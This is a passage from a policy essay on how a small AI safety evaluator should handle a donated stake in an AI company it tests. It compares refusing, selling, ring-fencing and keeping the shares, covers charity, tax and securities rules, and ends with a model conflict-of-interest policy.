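The published rules mostly don't cover funders. METR's rule on employees' donations comes closest, since it depends on who directed the gift. But Moskovitz and Tallinn are investors, not employees, so that rule alone wouldn't prevent METR from accepting their money or even their stock. Anthropic's criterion applies to equity that the evaluator holds. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The AAU's 2001 definition did include foundations affiliated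 with a university, but an independent donor like Good Ventures isn't affiliated in that sense with the groups it funds.

METR's test for staff could go further than any of these. Bak-Coleman applies it to funders and asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. Many reasonable people would trust those inspectors less, at least until they knew how much of the budget came from the investors and whether the investors had any say in the work. An evaluator could answer both questions in a paragraph if its funders were willing to disclose what they own.

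## What an AI safety nonprofit could adopt

An evaluator that wants a rule about owning shares in the companies it tests will have to write most of it itself, because other evaluators' published policies barely mention the subject. University guidance is a useful start, but it was written for institutions with thousands of employees and patients to protect.

The invented evaluator described earlier has a $60 million endowment, $36 million of it in shares of one AI company, Firm A. The evaluator has 20 employees and an annual budget of $2.7 million, which is 4.5 percent of the endowment. One donor gave it the 400,000 shares. Firm A is still private, and investors last paid $90 a share, which valued the company at $90 billion. The evaluator tests models from Firm A and three rivals before their release.

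### Who gets hurt if the assessment is wrong?

A university committee asks how badly a biased trial could hurt the volunteers. A test of an AI model usually has no volunteers, so the evaluator should ask how much harm a wrong assessment could cause if people relied on it. That depends on what they would do, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone else would catch the mistake in time.

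Disclosing the shares is probably enough if the evaluator ranks models already on sale by how well they write code. Anyone can rerun that test in an afternoon, and a customer misled by the ranking buys a slightly worse product. While it owns the shares, however, the evaluator should not test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Firm A may release the model because of a reassuring result that no other outsider has the access to check.

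Disclosure also protects fewer people than it does in medicine. A hospital can tell volunteers about the shares it holds before they agree to surgery, but the victims of a misused AI model may never have heard of the evaluator.

The evaluator gains financially if it reassures people about Firm A, and it may gain if it criticizes a rival. A warning about Firm A would cost it money, so readers have less reason to discount one. If the staff discover a serious danger in Firm A's model while the evaluator still owns the shares, they should publish a warning immediately and disclose the holding. The warning may still be milder than it should be, so another evaluator should repeat the test as soon as possible.

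### Refusing the gift

Refusing the shares removes the financial interest completely, though some temptation remains if the donor might make another offer. Refusing also leaves the evaluator with a $24 million endowment and $1.62 million less to spend each year, an amount that would pay for 12 of its 20 employees. The board should make this decision, because a director who has to find the money for 12 salaries is badly placed to judge the conflict.

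The evaluator can first ask for cash instead of shares. A donor who sold the shares would owe federal tax of up to 23.8 percent of the gain, or about $8.6 million if the shares had cost almost nothing. The donor can avoid the tax by giving the shares to a donor-advised fund, which can sell them and send the evaluator the proceeds. This makes the gift less certain, because such funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes points out, and the donor might recommend a different charity. Like any specific pledge, the promise counts as a conflict until the cash arrives or the donor decides against the gift.

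The board also needs to know who is giving each share. Anthropic matches the shares that its longer-serving employees pledge at three to one. If such an employee pledged $9 million of stock and the match went to the same charity, the charity would receive $36 million, including $27 million from the company. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies would have to turn down the $27 million, even if it accepted the employee's $9 million.

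### Conditions to settle before accepting

Nearly every American state has enacted a version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act*, a model law on how charities invest. According to its official comments, a donor's terms are legally binding only if they are in writing and both sides knew or should have known about them. The evaluator can therefore sell donated shares even if the donor has said she hopes it will keep them for ten years, but it generally has to keep them if the gift agreement requires it. The charity's own fundraising appeals can become part of the terms, so the evaluator should not advertise that it will hold donated stock as a permanent investment.

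A charity can't easily remove a written condition from a gift later. According to *Navigating the New Endowment Landscape Under UPMIFA and FAS 117-1*, if a fund is smaller than $25,000 and more than 20 years old, the charity can remove the condition by notifying the state attorney general and waiting 60 days. The evaluator's gift is 1,440 times that size limit, so the evaluator would have to persuade the donor or a court.

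Some conditions concern votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies. An evaluator that signed such a proxy would give up its influence over the company but keep its financial interest. It would also have a permanent agreement with the head of a company it tests, which would be hard to explain to readers.

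Private companies often restrict who may buy their shares. In May 2026 Anthropic warned buyers and sellers about unapproved deals and said it did not permit sales to special purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy a particular stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a restriction added after someone has acquired shares binds that holder only if they agree to it. The evaluator's lawyer should therefore check when Firm A adopted each restriction and what the donor signed. If the donor needed permission to give the shares away and never got it, the gift may be invalid.

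A company's power to block a sale of its shares is more troubling for an evaluator than for other charities. If the evaluator asked to sell, Firm A could delay its answer until it had seen the evaluator's next report, without mentioning the report. The evaluator should therefore get Firm A's written consent to a future sale before it accepts the shares.

### Selling as soon as possible

A completed sale ends the conflict and lets the evaluator keep the money, minus any discount it must accept. If a buyer of private shares wants 15 percent off, the evaluator receives $30.6 million instead of $36 million, a loss equal to two years of its budget. It could wait for Firm A to go public and hope for a better price, but companies often postpone their IPOs, and the evaluator could not responsibly test Firm A's models while it waited.

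The directors' legal duties favor selling. The uniform act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably determines that special circumstances justify an exception. It also requires the charity to decide "within a reasonable time" whether to keep or sell donated property. Michigan Legislature's *MCL 451 923* contains both duties in almost the same words. A written condition from the donor can override these duties, which is another reason to refuse such conditions. Because "a reasonable time" isn't a fixed number of days, the evaluator has to set its own deadline.

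If Firm A goes public, a lockup may delay the sale and release the shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic's schedule. Employees and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Up to 303 million more come out of lockup on December 15 and again on January 5, followed by 353 million on January 19 and another 353 million on February 2. A further 1.7 billion follow after the company's annual results. An evaluator on a schedule like this would have a conflict until it had sold its last share.

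Waiting to sell can be stressful. A charity with 400,000 Anthropic shares would have lost $9.5 million over the first three days of trading, or about three and a half years of the hypothetical evaluator's budget. Lockups usually also forbid hedges, which are bets that pay out if the price falls.

Insider trading law can block a sale even after the lockup ends, because an evaluator that tests unreleased models often knows things other investors don't. Federal securities rules give some protection to sales made under a plan the seller adopted in good faith before learning the information, so the board should fix the sale schedule before the staff receive confidential access to Firm A. If the staff already have access when the donor offers the shares, the evaluator may have to refuse the gift or pause the access until what they know is public or out of date.

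### Moving the shares to a separate entity

The evaluator could set up a foundation that owns the shares and pays the evaluator an annual grant. If the two boards had no members in common, nobody who supervised the research could decide when to sell. But the evaluator would still depend on Firm A's share price, and its staff would know that. The arrangement would also require legal fees, a second board and a second tax return.

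The incentive shrinks only if most of the money goes to other charities. If the foundation divided its $1.62 million annual payout equally among 50 charities, the evaluator would get $32,400 and have little reason to care about the share price, but it would have given away nearly all of the gift. Both boards would have to approve the transfer, and the evaluator's directors would have to explain why giving the money away served its charitable purpose.

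A private foundation also faces a legal limit on how much of a company it can own. Congress introduced the limit in 1969 to keep people from using foundations to retain control of their businesses, according to the IRS. A foundation and its insiders, such as large donors and managers, may together own up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, or 35 percent if an outsider controls the company. A foundation is exempt if it owns no more than 2 percent of the company's voting stock and no more than 2 percent of the value of all its stock, whatever its insiders own.

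The limit would not affect the invented gift, because $36 million is only 0.04 percent of Firm A, but it could matter for a smaller company. Suppose the $36 million gift were instead 12 percent of the voting stock in a start-up worth $300 million, and the donor kept another 30 percent. The donor's shares alone exceed the 20 percent limit, so the foundation must sell its whole stake within five years. If it doesn't, it faces a tax of 10 percent of the excess, or $3.6 million, and eventually a tax of 200 percent, or $72 million. The IRS can allow five more years for an unusually large gift if the foundation has tried hard to sell and has a credible plan (*IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets*).

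Moving the shares can create this problem, because the limit does not apply to most public charities but does apply to private foundations, donor-advised funds and some organizations set up to support other charities. The evaluator should also check its own status, since a public charity that gets too much of its money from one donor can become a private foundation. Transferring shares between foundations under the same control does not restart the five-year period.

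A foundation may also be unable to sell private shares back to the company, which is one of the easiest ways to sell them. If the company counts as one of the foundation's insiders, the sale is generally illegal unless the company offers the same terms to every owner. A company that had matched an employee's gift with its own shares might well count as an insider.

### Giving an outside manager an order to sell

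An outside manager can remove the staff's discretion over the sale, but the evaluator still has the conflict until the manager finishes selling. The board has to write the order to sell, and neither the board nor the staff should be able to change it afterward. A bank or broker hired only to carry out a sale should charge much less than one hired to manage the whole endowment.

The order might require the manager to sell each batch of shares within ten trading days of its release. It should not set a minimum price. If the board barred sales below $80, and rumors that Firm A's models were unsafe pushed the price down to $70, the sale would stop. The evaluator could then restart it by publishing a reassuring report.

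### Keeping the shares and dropping the research

The evaluator could keep the shares and stop studying Firm A. It would have to stop studying the three rivals too, since reports on them can affect Firm A's share price. This would prevent biased reports on the four companies, but the evaluator could still favor Firm A in less obvious ways, for example by publishing general papers that play down the risks of AI.

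The nonprofit would also give up most of its purpose. If the four companies account for 90 percent of its work, 18 of its 20 employees would need other work, and the public would lose an experienced evaluator. The board would have to make this choice, and might need consent from donors who gave money specifically for evaluations.

The directors would also need a reason not to diversify. The uniform act requires them to consider whether an asset has a "special relationship or special value" to the charity's purposes, and the board of an AI safety organization might argue that AI shares do. That argument is weak for an evaluator, because the shares would prevent it from doing the work it exists to do. It might be more convincing for a nonprofit that only teaches AI safety courses, but that nonprofit would still have to justify the financial risk.

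The hypothetical evaluator's best option is to have a donor-advised fund sell the shares and send it the cash. If the donor will only give shares directly, the evaluator should accept them only if it can reasonably expect to sell them all within a year. It should then instruct an outside manager to sell them, and it should pause its evaluations of the four companies until the sale is complete. The one-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a longer pause would leave many models untested.

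### Which university safeguards work for 20 people?

Under the associations' model, most members of a university's conflicts committee can be employees. A small organization such as the evaluator needs only three members, so it can improve on this by appointing only outsiders. Paying each member $2,000 a meeting for four meetings a year would cost $24,000, less than 1 percent of the evaluator's budget. The members should understand AI testing and own no significant AI shares, which may rule out many obvious candidates.

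The panel will do little good if the director fills it with friends. Ten evaluators could instead contribute $30,000 each to a shared review body with its own conflicts officer, much as some hospitals hire an independent review board, so that no evaluator chooses its own reviewers. The ten organizations' leaders would probably know one another, though, and might hesitate to be strict with a colleague who could review them next year.

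An organization that hires evaluators would have more power to enforce a rule on shareholdings. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 percent of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay evaluators, set eligibility requirements and rotate evaluators after a fixed period. If the fund also checked what evaluators owned, those that kept shares in AI companies would lose work.

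Publishing a complete list of holdings is also easier for a small organization than for a university, which may own shares in hundreds of companies through managers who don't want to reveal their choices. Once the evaluator has sold Firm A's shares, it might own only three index funds. Its staff already know what it owns, so publishing the list gives up no secrecy.

Other safeguards depend on the organization's size. A university with a $3 billion endowment could receive the same $36 million gift and have only 1.2 percent of its money in Firm A, compared with 60 percent for the evaluator. Firewalls between investment and research staff also don't work in an office as small as the evaluator's.

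Recusal is often impractical too. Evaluators tend to hire from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these hires usually can't sell their equity for some time. Suppose an evaluator has 12 researchers, four of whom used to work at Firm A and still own shares they can't yet sell. If those four include its only two computer security experts, the evaluator may have to decline to test Firm A's security. A large university could more easily find another professor to replace one who is recused.

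A university can also ask an outside doctor to make the sensitive decisions in a trial. Similarly, the evaluator could ask another organization to repeat its most important tests. Firm A would have to agree to give that organization access to an unreleased model, so the evaluator can't promise this safeguard in advance.

### Is there a good reason to keep AI shares?

If AI advances much faster than expected and Firm A's shares triple, the evaluator's endowment grows from $60 million to $132 million, and its annual spending rises from $2.7 million to $5.9 million just as it has more dangerous models to test. If AI progress stalls and the shares lose three-quarters of their value, it can spend only $1.5 million a year, but the risks it evaluates are also smaller. The investor Jaan Tallinn reasons similarly about his own holdings and donations.

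This argument is stronger for a funder than for an evaluator. The shares would rise in a boom but probably fall after a disaster. If one of Firm A's models caused a major accident and the shares fell by 80 percent, the evaluator would lose $28.8 million just when governments most wanted independent tests. A funder that plays no part in evaluations can keep AI shares and make grants in cash, but an evaluator still shouldn't rely on one such funder for most of its budget.

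An evaluator that sells early may miss large gains. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO*, and the IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion six months later. But investors who bought at the opening price lost 21 percent in the first three sessions. The evaluator has no good reason to think it can predict such movements better than other investors, except by using inside information that it shouldn't trade on.

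A safety organization with 0.04 percent of Firm A would have almost no power to make the company more careful by voting its shares. At some companies, even a much larger shareholder would struggle to win a vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven cofounders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

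A large endowment makes an evaluator less dependent on fees from AI companies, and $36 million in index funds does this at least as well as $36 million in Firm A's shares.

### A model policy

The invented evaluator could adopt the following policy before anyone offers it shares.

| Clause | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| **1. Coverage.** This policy covers shares and rights to shares, of any value, in a company we study or its close competitors. It includes specific promises of such gifts. It excludes diversified funds. | A narrow definition could miss small holdings, pledges and shares in rivals. |
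| **2. Acceptance.** The board may accept such shares only if we can expect to sell them all within a year. The donor and the company must agree in writing that we may sell. We accept no conditions on voting or research, and no shares from a company we study, including matching gifts. | A donor or studied firm could delay the sale or gain influence over our work. |
| **3. Sale.** An outside manager must sell the shares within ten trading days of the first date on which we may sell them. There is no minimum price. The board must give this order before our staff receive confidential information about the company. | We could wait for a higher price or trade on inside information. |
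| **4. Pause.** Until the sale is complete, we will not evaluate the company or its close competitors. We will still publish urgent warnings, and will disclose the shares when we do. | People could rely on a biased assessment, or a pause could hide a danger. |
| **5. Exceptions.** Three outsiders appointed by a shared review body may allow an evaluation during the pause if nobody else can do it and waiting would put people at risk. They must publish their reasons. | We could exaggerate our own importance to justify keeping both the shares and the work. |
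| **6. Staff and directors.** Anyone who owns shares covered by this policy must stay out of decisions and research about the company and its close competitors until they have sold them. | A person could influence a report for private gain. |
| **7. Publication.** We will publish our holdings every quarter, and every report will list relevant shares we owned at any time during the project. We will name each funder that provides more than 10 percent of our budget and ask it to disclose its AI shares. | Readers could miss a recent sale or a funder's financial interest. |
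| **8. Changes.** A change that weakens this policy takes effect six months after we publish it and does not apply to gifts already offered. | The board could abandon the rules when a large gift arrives. |
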